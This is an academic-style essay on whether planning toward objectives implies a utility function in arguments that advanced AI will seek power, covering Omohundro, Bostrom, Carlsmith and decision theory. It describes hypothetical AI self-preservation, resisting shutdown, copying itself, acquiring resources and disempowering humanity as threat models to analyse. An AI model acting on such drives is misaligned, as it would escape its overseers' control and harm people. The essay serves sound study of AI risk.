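# Does planning toward objectives bring the utility function back into arguments that AI will seek power?

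## The power-seeking argument with and without a utility function

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means are useful for most final goals, the things an agent pursues for their own sake, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue the same means. These means include staying in existence and gathering resources. The claim supports an argument that advanced AI systems would by default seek power, including power over people, across a wide range of goals.

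Early versions of the argument, from 2008 onward, described the AI as maximizing a utility function, which economists use to represent how much better one outcome is for an agent than another. Later versions, especially one that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021, assume only that the AI uses a model of the world to plan toward objectives. An objective here is whatever a planner uses to rate outcomes or plans. The newer assumption sounds weaker, but whether it is, and whether the argument still works if so, depends on how much structure an objective must have.

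### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

Suppose a courier has one parcel to deliver. There are three possible outcomes: the parcel arrives by noon, it arrives in the evening, or it does not arrive. The courier prefers them in that order. If she takes the motorway, there is a 70 percent chance that the parcel arrives by noon and a 30 percent chance that traffic stops her and it never arrives. If she takes the back roads, it arrives in the evening for certain. Each route gives her a lottery, which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. (A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one ticket.)

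She can't choose a road from her order of preference alone, because the motorway offers a chance of something better than the back roads and a risk of something worse. A utility function adds the missing information by assigning a number to each outcome, say 1 for delivery at noon, 0.6 for delivery in the evening and 0 for no delivery. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. For the motorway that is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and for the back roads it is 0.6. An expected utility maximizer always picks the option with the highest expected utility, so she takes the motorway.

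If the evening's number rises to 0.8, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but the back roads now win by 0.8 to 0.7. So the numbers, unlike the ranking, show where the evening falls between the best and worst outcomes, measured by the risk the courier would take to do better.

In general terms, as Bales sets it out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the expected utility of an act *a* is

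EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*ₐ),

where the sum runs over the possible states *s* of the world, Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief that *s* is the actual state, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what the act leads to in that state. To call an AI system an expected utility maximizer can mean that it stores such numbers and does the sum. It can also mean only that the system chooses as if it did, whatever goes on inside. Bales works with the second and weaker meaning, which is enough for predicting behavior.

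### Omohundro and Bostrom

The older argument dates from March 2008, when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented his paper *The Basic AI Drives* at a conference in Memphis. His main example in the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot. He warned that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

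Omohundro's argument starts from goals, with an intelligent system defined as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Once the system is powerful enough, it can change its own software. A bad change could spoil everything it does afterwards, so it has reason to first work out exactly what its goals are. A realistic system will have several. A robot that should play both chess and checkers, for example, has to weigh one against the other, and Omohundro introduces the utility function to do this weighing.

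Omohundro used a theorem from economics to argue that a self-improving AI would come to have a utility function. In his version, an agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, or it is open to exploitation and can lose resources without getting anything it values in return. He gives the example of a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Markets and natural selection put pressure only on faults that some competitor is already exploiting. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would instead look for every fault it could have and remove those that didn't take too many resources to fix. In the limit, it would become the rational agent of economic theory.

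Three of the drives follow quickly. The AI protects its utility function, because a later version of itself with a different one would work toward something else. It protects its own existence, because a chess robot cannot play when it is switched off. It gathers space, time, energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal. The arguments for the last two drives hardly need the theorem. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later made the case for self-protection as a single conditional: if an agent's goal is to play good chess, and it cannot play when it is off, then it should try to stay on. This argument uses a goal and a fact about what the goal requires, but no utility function.

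Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave instrumental convergence its name. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them makes an agent more likely to achieve its goal across many different final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology, and resources.

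Bostrom's thesis requires a goal that is either achieved or not, and a probability of achieving it. It does not mention utility. One can write such a goal as a utility function with two values, 1 for success and 0 for failure, but the agent does not need to assign values to partial successes, such as the courier's 0.6.

Utility appears elsewhere in the paper, and in one place the conclusion depends on the agent maximizing it. Bostrom considered an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If it maximizes expected utility, it may never stop. After making the 32, it can keep spending resources on rechecking its count, since each check slightly raises the probability of success, and it will continue as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. An agent content with being 99 percent sure would stop much sooner.

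Bostrom also did not rely on exploitation the way Omohundro had. He granted that a bookmaker can take money from an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability. But an agent that expects not to meet such a bookmaker, or that does not bet, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are, and may save effort. By 2012, then, the claim that certain means are useful for most goals was already somewhat separate from the claim that AI systems will turn into utility maximizers.

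### Carlsmith's six premises

Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that power played little explicit part in either account. Later writers grouped survival, resources, information and self-improvement under that heading. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses the word informally for whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment, such as money, computing power, social influence and control over infrastructure. He acknowledges that this makes it nearly true by definition that power is useful. He treats whether AI systems with bad objectives would seek it as an empirical question.

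His argument for existential risk has six premises, each of which takes the earlier ones as given. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion; that make and carry out plans toward objectives (agentic planning); and that understand what gaining or keeping power over people would lead to (strategic awareness).
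2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, for instance more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
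6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5 percent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Thorstad explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that instrumental convergence is used to support the third and fourth premises. Power would help systems achieve many different objectives, which is the reason to expect some of them to seek it. Developers would also have trouble finding useful objectives that power wouldn't help achieve, which is part of why safe systems are hard to build.

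Near the start of the report, Carlsmith says he wants to avoid relying on models of "utility function maximization" and related concepts, and to respond to objections that critics had raised since the early work. These aims are clearly connected, because several people had disputed the claim that capable agents must be utility maximizers. In an early challenge, *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that the full calculation takes too much computation for any real agent, and that humans, who are not utility maximizers, mostly avoid being repeatedly exploited. They added that an agent might think it dangerous to turn itself into a maximizer, since it could permanently lose any value it had left out of the function, and that a group of agents might agree to give up strict rationality to preserve cohesion.

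Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose work comes first among the objections that Carlsmith cites, showed in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any agent can be described as perfectly maximizing a utility function. The function gives 1 whenever the agent does what it would have done anyway, and 0 otherwise. Even a robot that spins in place forever maximizes a function of this kind. So even if every intelligent system can be described as a utility maximizer, we cannot infer from this that the system is trying to bring anything about, and the worry about power-seeking applies to systems that are trying to do so.

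Whether coherence arguments give reason to expect goal-directed behavior was still disputed when Carlsmith's report appeared in April 2021. A month earlier, Grace (2021) had replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the pressure toward coherence does make such behavior more likely. An argument for AI risk that began from planning rather than utility maximization might not have to win this dispute first.

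Later work further supports that caution. Bales examined the exploitation argument axiom by axiom and found that it fails for at least one of the conditions that an expected utility maximizer has to meet. For example, suppose the courier would never accept any risk of losing the parcel, however small, for an earlier delivery. No ordinary utility function fits her, but nobody has shown how a series of trades could lead her to a sure loss.

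Some work on power-seeking still relies on a utility function. Tarsney, who aims to make the idea of convergent power-seeking precise, assumes an expected utility maximizer throughout. He calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption" and is skeptical of the exploitation argument for it. Thorstad observes that many arguments that AI systems will pursue a means because it is useful still treat those systems as optimizing goals, often in something like the expected utility sense.

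### What the newer premise leaves open

Carlsmith's premise does not mention a utility function, but it may still imply one. It does if any system that makes plans in pursuit of objectives, and uses those objectives to choose among its plans, must have a utility function. In that case, the newer argument assumes as much as the older one did, and every objection to the older assumption also applies to the newer argument.

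If it need not, the next question is whether power still has instrumental value for such a planner. This was easy to answer in the older argument, because a maximizer can put a number on what any extra resource is worth to it and compare that with what it would have to give up. A planner with less structure may have no such number. The courier, for example, has only a ranking. If someone offers her a private road that gets the parcel there by noon for certain, she has every reason to accept. But if the road is open only four days in five, and she would have to give up the back roads to use it, her ranking does not settle whether she should accept. Gaining power in the real world is usually more like the second offer, because an agent has to give up or risk something to get it.

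## What the planning premise says

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith says a system engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries out those plans. He thinks this is close to plain agency, but he prefers the word "planning" because it is harder to apply loosely. For example, people will say that a thermostat is trying to keep a house at a certain temperature, but few would say it is planning to.

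Carlsmith models planning on a familiar kind of human thinking, such as working out how to get from New York to San Francisco and then making the trip, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove doesn't count because it is a reflex, and much of ordinary human behavior may be closer to a reflex than to planning. Carlsmith does not draw a sharp line between them. All complex thinking consists of many simple steps, so a system that contains reflex-like steps may still be planning.

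### The two parts of planning

In Carlsmith's account, a planner has a model of the world that represents how its actions cause outcomes. It uses this model to select actions whose outcomes "rate highly" by some criteria, which may be quite complicated. These criteria are its objectives.

Part (a) explains how a system that does not value power for its own sake could still seek it. A thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature drops below a set point. It has no representation of what the heating does to the room, so it cannot discover that shutting a window would also work. A system with a causal model can find new means to the same end, and gaining power may be one of them.

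The model has to be broad enough, though. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans with a model that covers only the board, so it cannot represent what would happen if it had more computing power. Carlsmith therefore lists strategic awareness as a separate property. A system has it only if it plans with models that would let it answer such questions about as well as people can.

Part (b) mentions outcomes that rate highly, which need not be the ones that rate highest. Suppose the courier is content with any delivery before nightfall. Part (b) still describes her if she takes the first road she thinks of that gets her there in time, without comparing it to the others.

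Part (b) is also worded as though each action led to only one outcome. The motorway gives the courier a chance of a noon delivery and a risk of no delivery, and (b) doesn't determine how highly such a mixture rates. Any planner that acts under uncertainty must have some way of choosing in such cases, but the definition doesn't specify it.

Two kinds of algorithm carry out (a) and (b) explicitly. One searches through possible sequences of actions and evaluates each one. The other starts from a desired end-state and works backwards to actions that would produce it. The first needs an objective that provides some way to compare the results of different sequences, while the second may need only a test for whether a state is the desired one.

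### What Carlsmith does not assume

Carlsmith follows the definition with a long list of things he does not assume, including two that bear directly on utility. He does not assume that the objectives involve an explicitly represented "objective function" of the kind found in formal optimization problems, or that it is helpful to think of the planner as maximizing expected utility.

Objectives without a utility function are easy to picture. *On Goal-Models*, a recent post, proposes thinking of a goal as a model of how the world should be, and gives the example of wanting to build a great cathedral. An architect may have a strong sense of the ideal cathedral but be unable to score how far a given building falls short of it, or to choose between gambles that offer different chances of different cathedrals. A simpler case is a rocket fixed on a target, which repeatedly checks its course and corrects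 it without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

The post also says that this picture becomes strained when the goal is distant. A high school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer toward it in this way, and first has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. A system that gains power now to use it later is in much the same position. A bare ideal therefore gives little guidance in the cases that matter most for power-seeking.

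Other items on Carlsmith's list concern when a system plans and what it plans about. Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant across circumstances, and it need not plan all the time. It may take up a goal only when someone gives it a task, and its plan may consist of a single action. Its parts may do no planning of their own. It may only be able to answer questions, or it may plan only how to divide up its own computing resources. It may also be hard to tell whether a system is planning.

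Carlsmith also does not assume that the system can modify itself or keep learning. Omohundro expected an AI to acquire a utility function by repairing itself. Without that self-repair, Carlsmith's planner may keep its inconsistencies indefinitely.

With these disclaimers, the definition covers many systems that would have little use for power, such as a question-answering system that plans each answer separately, by criteria that vary from question to question. A definition this broad makes it easier to argue that people will build agentic planners, but harder to argue that those planners will seek power just because they plan.

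### Close enough to predict

People dispute whether humans actually do (a) and (b), let alone run anything like a formal planning algorithm. Carlsmith sets this dispute aside and requires only that humans come close enough that we can sometimes predict what they will do by assuming (a) and (b). He holds AI systems to the same standard and places no specific constraints on their algorithms or on how they represent things. He writes as though planners really do use models to choose plans, but he assumes that any difference between doing this and merely behaving as if they did would not affect the predictions.

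This makes the planning premise more demanding than the older one in one respect. Shah's utility function for the spinning robot only restates what the robot does, so it can't be used to predict anything new. To predict what a planner will do, one has to infer it from the planner's objectives and beliefs, including in situations where nobody has observed it. So some things that count as utility maximizers in the weak, as-if sense are not planners.

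Carlsmith excludes thermostats, bottle caps, balls rolling down hills, forest fires and robots that twitch at random. Forest fires, an example Katja Grace often uses, meet many proposed definitions of agency because they tend to bring about the same type of outcome fairly robustly, but they have no model of what they are about to burn.

In 2021, he considered MuZero a clear case of an agentic planner but was unsure about AlphaStar. MuZero, a DeepMind system, learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to plan its moves. AlphaStar plays the video game StarCraft and carries out complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he thought it was unclear how far it represents the long-term consequences of its actions.

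Another difficulty is that a language model like GPT-3, which is trained to predict human text, might do something like planning when it generates text, and its output may not show whether it does. It would be a planner only if it chose its words because of what they would bring about, so writing an excellent business plan when prompted for one isn't enough.

The standard is hardest to apply to a system like AlphaStar. Suppose it has learned from an enormous number of games which responses work, but has no representation of where they lead. In familiar positions, its play might look exactly like a planner's. The two would differ in a situation unlike any in their training, where only the planner could work out what to do. A good record in familiar situations is therefore weak evidence that a system meets the standard. For many AI systems, a real opportunity to gain power over people would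 be an unfamiliar situation.

### Whether the premise is circular

Later in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith states the prediction his argument needs. By default, we should expect a system to seek power in a given circumstance if it would be planning there in pursuit of problematic objectives, if seeking power there would promote those objectives, and if its models put it in a position to recognize this. He adds that he has tried to build "something like the validity of such predictions" into his definitions of agentic planning and strategic awareness.

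The argument may seem circular. If "planner" means a system that uses whatever means would promote its objectives, including power, then planners by definition seek power when it is useful.

A definition like that makes the prediction easy to derive, but it also makes it harder to show that any particular system is a planner. Suppose someone watches the courier for a month and finds that she always takes the road she expects to be quickest. The observer concludes that she is a planner and predicts that she will use a new bridge if it is quicker. But if being a planner includes being willing to use the bridge, watching her on the old roads for a month has not established that she is one, because she may be afraid of heights and avoid the bridge.

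The case for power-seeking has the same structure. Developers can watch a system plan coding projects and experiments, but they also need to know whether it would plan the same way when the useful step is to take power. A definition cannot settle this. The premise is not circular, but it shifts much of the burden of proof to whether real systems will be planners in the full sense. Even someone who accepts that planners seek useful power by definition still needs evidence for that.

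Carlsmith also allows that a system could plan without seeking power. He calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim and describes a hypothetical exception, a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to plan to supply only one. Its model of the world is good enough to represent how gaining power would help it meet this objective, but it never considers such plans. Training might produce systems like this, since it would presumably select strongly against any power-seeking that developers can observe.

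Carlsmith thinks this is possible but delicate, because such a system would have a broad and accurate model of the world yet would have to skip over the same useful fact every time. People rarely consider murdering anyone, which may seem similar, but Carlsmith replies that murder usually does not promote their objectives, partly because most people object to murder in itself. He expects people to consider it more often where it would consistently promote their objectives, as it perhaps would for sociopaths in much more violent and lawless surroundings.

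If the grid system is possible, the "by default" claim could turn out to be false of the systems that developers train. Carlsmith says this part of the argument is one of the most likely places for his abstractions to mislead, partly because it is easy to confuse weaker and stronger notions of planning.

### An argument without objectives

In a footnote, Carlsmith sketches a version of the argument that does without objectives, plans and models. Let X be some type of outcome.

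1. The system behaves in ways that promote X in a wide range of complex circumstances.
2. We should expect this behavior to generalize to circumstance C.
3. In C, seeking power would promote X.
4. Therefore, we should expect the system to seek power in C.

An experiment that Carlsmith describes elsewhere in the report fits this version well. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated environment with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and gave neither team a direct reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to block the entrance to their room. The seekers learned to get in using a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside the room. It is unclear how much planning either team did, but we can explain what they learned without knowing that, because controlling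 the objects helped them win.

The drawback of this version is that the argument now depends mostly on step 2. Carlsmith finds the step plausible for a system that developers have optimized across a wide enough range of circumstances. But those developers may also have selected against any power-seeking they could see, which OpenAI was not doing in the hide-and-seek experiment. Such a system has both promoted X and avoided power. In C it cannot fully do both, and its past behavior alone does not show which pattern will continue.

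The planning version gives a more definite answer, which is that the system will do what promotes its objectives. A habit of avoiding power will hold it back only if the habit has become one of those objectives or limits which plans it considers. Carlsmith also points out that a general ability to cause X may itself involve planning and strategic awareness, in which case the system is a planner after all. He remains open to the version without objectives, but thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on expecting something like planning toward objectives to develop.

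### Other definitions of a planner

One of Carlsmith's disclaimers responds to a stricter definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that "score high" on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. It arguably still has what Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioral objective, meaning an objective that its behavior appears to optimize, but that objective may be just to behave like a bottle cap.

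This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's in that it requires an explicit function, and it is not obvious what would count as explicit representation in a neural network or a brain. But it is also wider, because it does not require a causal model of the world. Hubinger and colleagues count the learning algorithms that adjust a neural network's parameters as optimizers, though these algorithms need not represent anything about the world in which the network will operate. They assume that search gives a system enough structure for us to expect coherent objectives, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

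Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, require less of the objective. They say that a policy, meaning a trained system's way of choosing actions, plans toward internally represented goals if it regularly chooses what to do by predicting whether the result will fall within "some favored set of outcomes". Such a set only separates the outcomes inside it from those outside, which is less detailed than the courier's ranking of three.

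Ngo and colleagues' first illustration is PlaNet, a system that learns a model of its environment. At each step, it generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and estimates the total reward along the way. If its reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, those outcomes are its goals. Because PlaNet estimates a total reward for each sequence, it can calculate how much better one is than another. The definition does not require a utility function, but PlaNet, one of its clearest examples, has something very like one. Ngo and colleagues leave open how far networks without a separate model of this kind also plan, the same uncertainty Carlsmith had about AlphaStar.

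A fourth definition comes from *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which argues that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". The host of the Center for AI Policy's podcast read the definition to Michael Cohen, the paper's first author. It covers any algorithm that is built to make plans and that favors one plan, A, over another, B, when it "expects" A to be "more conducive" to a particular goal over a long period.

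"Expects" could mean that the agent simply believes A will further the goal more than B will, or that it compares probability-weighted averages of how far each plan would further the goal, which requires a number for each outcome. This definition also compares plans, while the other three only require results that are good in some sense. An agent that always followed such preferences, and had no cycles among them, would end up with a plan it ranked no lower than any alternative. This definition therefore comes closest of the four to maximization, even though it does not use the word "highest". Cohen said in the interview that it would be invalid to infer danger directly from the definition, since some agents that meet it would be harmless.

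*P₂B*, a post about why planners try to become better planners, is closer to Carlsmith. It defines planning as using a world model to predict the consequences of possible actions and taking the actions with "good predicted consequences". A set of heuristics that approximates this procedure also counts as planning, much as Carlsmith counts anything close enough.

| Definition | What the system selects or prefers | "Expected" | "Highest" |
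|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | actions leading to outcomes that "rate highly" | no | no |
| Hubinger and colleagues | elements that "score high" on an explicit objective function | no | no |
| Ngo and colleagues | behaviors predicted to lead to a favored set of outcomes | no | no |
| Cohen and colleagues | the plan it expects to be "more conducive" to a goal | "expects" | no |
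| *P₂B* | actions with "good predicted consequences" | no | no |

### Carlsmith's conditions of 2025

Carlsmith came to think that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. In a 2025 essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith listed conditions that an AI has to meet before it will seek power in the way that worries him most. Four of them concern agency:

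- **Planning ability.** The AI can search over plans, choose between them by some criteria, and carry them out.
- **Behavior driven by planning.** The AI uses this ability in the case at hand. A language model may be able to plan well and still produce a particular piece of text without choosing it for its consequences.
- **Coherent execution.** The AI's later behavior does not undermine the plan it has chosen. People often fail this condition, for example when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't.
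- **Consideration of plans to take power.** The AI's search includes at least one such plan.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of this list, describes two ways an AI can fail the last condition. In the first, the AI is like someone who goes to fetch a coffee and doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and who would reject the plan at once if it came to mind. In the second, it is like a sociopath who feels no guilt but might fail to think of robbing an elderly neighbor, though the robbery would be very profitable. Only the sociopath is making a mistake by their own standards, and an AI like this might seek power as soon as it thought of the plan.

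The AI must also be motivated at least partly by a concern for outcomes in the world. This concern can be slight, and the AI need not value the outcome for its own sake. It might want only to act in ways that an imagined evaluator would approve of. If the evaluator would approve of bringing about a real outcome, power could still help the AI do so.

The AI must also care about outcomes far enough ahead for it to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into more computers, even if they would help. Cohen described to the Center for AI Policy a proposed agent that would be deliberately limited in this way. It would work in a sealed room with a human and care only about its reward during the current episode, which would end before the door opened. It might understand how its actions would affect the whole world, but it would have no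 reason to influence anything outside the room.

Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents meet many of these conditions. He expects the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, to hold by default, because companies want assistants that can complete a week-long coding project or help run a business. He finds the time horizon harder to judge, since many useful tasks are short and he sees no strong commercial case for an AI that plans over an unlimited future.

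Several of the conditions are weaker versions of assumptions that Carlsmith chose not to make in 2021. Planning must drive the AI's behavior when it seeks power, though not all the time. Its objectives can change, but not so much that it abandons the plan halfway, and they must extend far enough into the future for it to gain power and use it. None of this requires a measure of how much better one outcome is than another. The earlier version uses such a measure only in a further set of conditions, on whether the AI's incentives favor taking power overall. There, Carlsmith assumes that the AI's decisions follow "a roughly expected-value-like calculus".

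## When choosing plans by their objectives amounts to maximizing utility

Carlsmith leaves the utility function out of his definition of planning, but a critic can reply that choosing between plans brings it back. Each available plan is a lottery over outcomes, and the planner picks one by comparing how well they serve its objectives. If it does this consistently, the critic argues, the chosen plan must have more of some quantity than the others, and that quantity is expected utility, whatever it is called.

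For some planners, the critic is provably right.

### Goals that a plan either meets or misses

Suppose a planner has a single goal, which every outcome either meets or misses, and it always picks the plan most likely to meet it. Let U(*o*) be 1 if outcome *o* meets the goal and 0 if it does not. The expected utility of a plan *p* is then

EU(*p*) = Σ P(*o* given *p*) × U(*o*) = P(goal met, given *p*).

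If outcomes that meet the goal have utility 1 and all others have utility 0, a plan's expected utility equals its probability of success. So the plan most likely to succeed has the highest expected utility, whether or not the planner represents a utility function.

This also covers planners who are unsure what counts as success. Suppose the courier doesn't know how soon her customer needs the parcel. Noon is certainly early enough, failing to deliver is certainly a failure, and she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the evening is early enough. If all she wants is to meet the deadline, the back roads give her a 60 percent chance and the motorway gives her 70 percent. The utilities 1, 0.6 and 0 produced the same figures, but here she hasn't asked herself how much she values anything.

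This works quite generally. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, showed that one can read the expected utility of a lottery over sums of money as the probability that it does at least as well as a second, independent lottery, which acts as a benchmark. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved a similar result for agents who have to estimate the probabilities themselves. If *T* is the uncertain target, the chance that plan *d* meets it is

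P(*d* meets *T*) = Σ P(*x* is at least as good as *T*) × P(*x* given *d*),

which is an expected utility with U(*x*) equal to the chance that *x* meets the target. The translation also runs the other way. If an agent's choices satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, nobody can tell from them whether it is maximizing expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target.

This supports the critic's suspicion that replacing "utility" with "objective" may change only the vocabulary. But translating targets into utilities requires the target to be independent of what the plan produces. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor with two portfolios. Both may earn the same nominal return, one when inflation is high and the other when it is low. The investor needs a higher return when inflation is high, so no single utility assigned to that return can reflect how likely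 it is to be enough. Counting "8 percent with high inflation" and "8 percent with low inflation" as two outcomes fixes this. That seems reasonable here, but someone who could split outcomes whenever choices didn't fit a utility function could make any choices fit one.

### Several goals with fixed exchange rates

Most useful tasks involve more than one goal. Suppose a planner can measure how far an outcome furthers each of *n* goals, and trades them off at fixed rates, so that a unit of the first is always worth, say, two units of the second. Write *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the amounts and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ for the weights. The utility of an outcome is the weighted sum

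U = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

and because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

EU = *w*₁E[*x*₁] + … + *w*ₙE[*x*ₙ],

where E[*x*] is the average amount that the plan would produce. A planner that predicts these averages, weights them, adds them up and picks the plan with the highest total is therefore an expected utility maximizer.

Fixed rates are a strong assumption, however. Suppose a system that supplies electricity to two towns has three plans. The first gives 10 units to the eastern town and none to the western one, the second does the reverse, and the third gives each town 4 units. No fixed weights favor the third plan, because giving 10 units to whichever town has the larger weight always scores higher. But anyone who wants to keep the lights on in both towns would choose the third plan. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that some of the best available compromises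 are ones no linear weighting would select. It makes this point against researchers who defended a single reward number on the grounds that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

A system that aims for balance can still have a utility function. It could, for example, rate each outcome by how much the worse-supplied town receives. Its choice may then depend on whether it applies this function before or after averaging. Suppose it could also toss a coin to decide which town gets the 10 units. Each town would receive 5 units on average, so if the system applies its function to the averages, the coin toss scores 5 and beats the balanced plan's 4. If it applies the function to each outcome and then averages, the coin toss scores 0, because one town gets nothing whichever way the coin lands.

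A system that uses averages in this way prefers the coin toss to either of its possible results, both of which the system rates at 0. An expected utility maximizer cannot have this preference, because the expected utility of a fair coin toss lies halfway between the utilities of its two results.

A planner can apply its utility function to average results or to each possible result, and both methods have their uses. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos every day. The company cares about its average power use, speed and delay, so it can sensibly apply its utility function to those averages. A patient who will have a treatment only once cares about how good the result will be, so the function should apply to each possible result. If the function is a weighted sum, the same policy is best under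 both methods, but with other functions the best policy may differ. A planner can therefore combine measurable goals with an exact formula, always pick the plan with the highest score, and still not maximize the expected utility of outcomes.

### What a ranking can settle

The criteria in Carlsmith's definition may be ordinal, ranking the outcomes without assigning them numbers. A cardinal rating also shows how large the gaps between outcomes are relative to one another. A ranking alone does not determine whether a planner should choose the middle of three outcomes for certain or an even chance of the best or the worst, just as the courier's ranking did not determine which road she should take.

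*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a utility function can express any complete and transitive ranking of a countable set of outcomes, and one can then extend the function to lotteries by averaging. But many functions express the same ranking, because the gaps between the numbers can change without changing the order of the outcomes, and these functions can lead to different choices between lotteries. Only changes to the zero point and the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, are sure to leave every choice between lotteries unchanged.

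A ranking of outcomes is enough to choose between two lotteries when one stochastically dominates the other. This means we can turn the dominated lottery into the dominating one by moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones. Equivalently, for every outcome, the dominating lottery gives at least as high a chance of getting that outcome or a better one, and for at least one outcome the chance is higher.

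For the courier, the two chances to compare are these. If the private road is closed, the parcel does not arrive.

| Route | Chance of noon delivery | Chance of evening delivery or better |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 70% | 70% |
| Back roads | 0% | 100% |
| Private road, always open | 100% | 100% |
| Private road, open four days in five | 80% | 80% |

The private road dominates every other route if it is always open. If it is open only four days in five, it still dominates the motorway but not the back roads. Her ranking alone therefore justifies giving up the motorway for it, but doesn't settle whether she should give up the back roads.

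We can see why a ranking settles these choices and no others by writing expected utility as a series of steps. If *o*₁ is the worst outcome and *o*ₙ is the best,

EU = U(*o*₁) + Σ [U(*o*ₖ) − U(*o*ₖ₋₁)] × P(*o*ₖ or better),

where the sum runs from *k* = 2 to *n*. Each term in square brackets is the gain in utility from moving one step up the ranking, and it is positive for every utility function that respects the ranking. If one lottery dominates another, it has the higher expected utility on all of these functions. If neither dominates, each has the better chance at some step, and we can make either of them win by making that step large enough.

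When there are only two outcomes, there is only one step, so dominance ranks all plans by their chance of success. Deriving a utility function for a planner with a yes-or-no goal was easy because the planner only had to prefer success to failure and a higher chance of success to a lower one. The numbers 1 and 0 are arbitrary, since any two numbers would lead to the same choices as long as success had the higher one. The critic does recover a utility function here, but it adds nothing to the description of the goal. With three outcomes, the critic needs a further fact about the planner.

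### Rating highly and rating highest

All the planners so far have picked the plan they rate highest, which Carlsmith's definition does not require.

Even a planner that has a utility function may be unable to maximize it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a result by Camara that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably compute the choices that the rationality axioms require, so agents can only maximize approximately. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly criticizes the classical picture, in which agents somehow maximize over an exponentially large space of possible trajectories.

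An argument that AI will seek power can use a utility function without assuming that the AI maximizes it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also covers other decision rules based on expected utility, such as one that makes an option more likely to be chosen the higher its expected utility is. These arguments still rely on numerical utilities.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

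In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly what expected utility requires. An agent's preferences between lotteries fit the maximization of some expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
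- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) illustrates the axioms with an apple, a banana and a piece of chocolate. Under the independence axiom, if you prefer the apple to the banana, you should also prefer a coin toss for the apple or the chocolate to the same toss for the banana or the chocolate, whatever the coin's odds.

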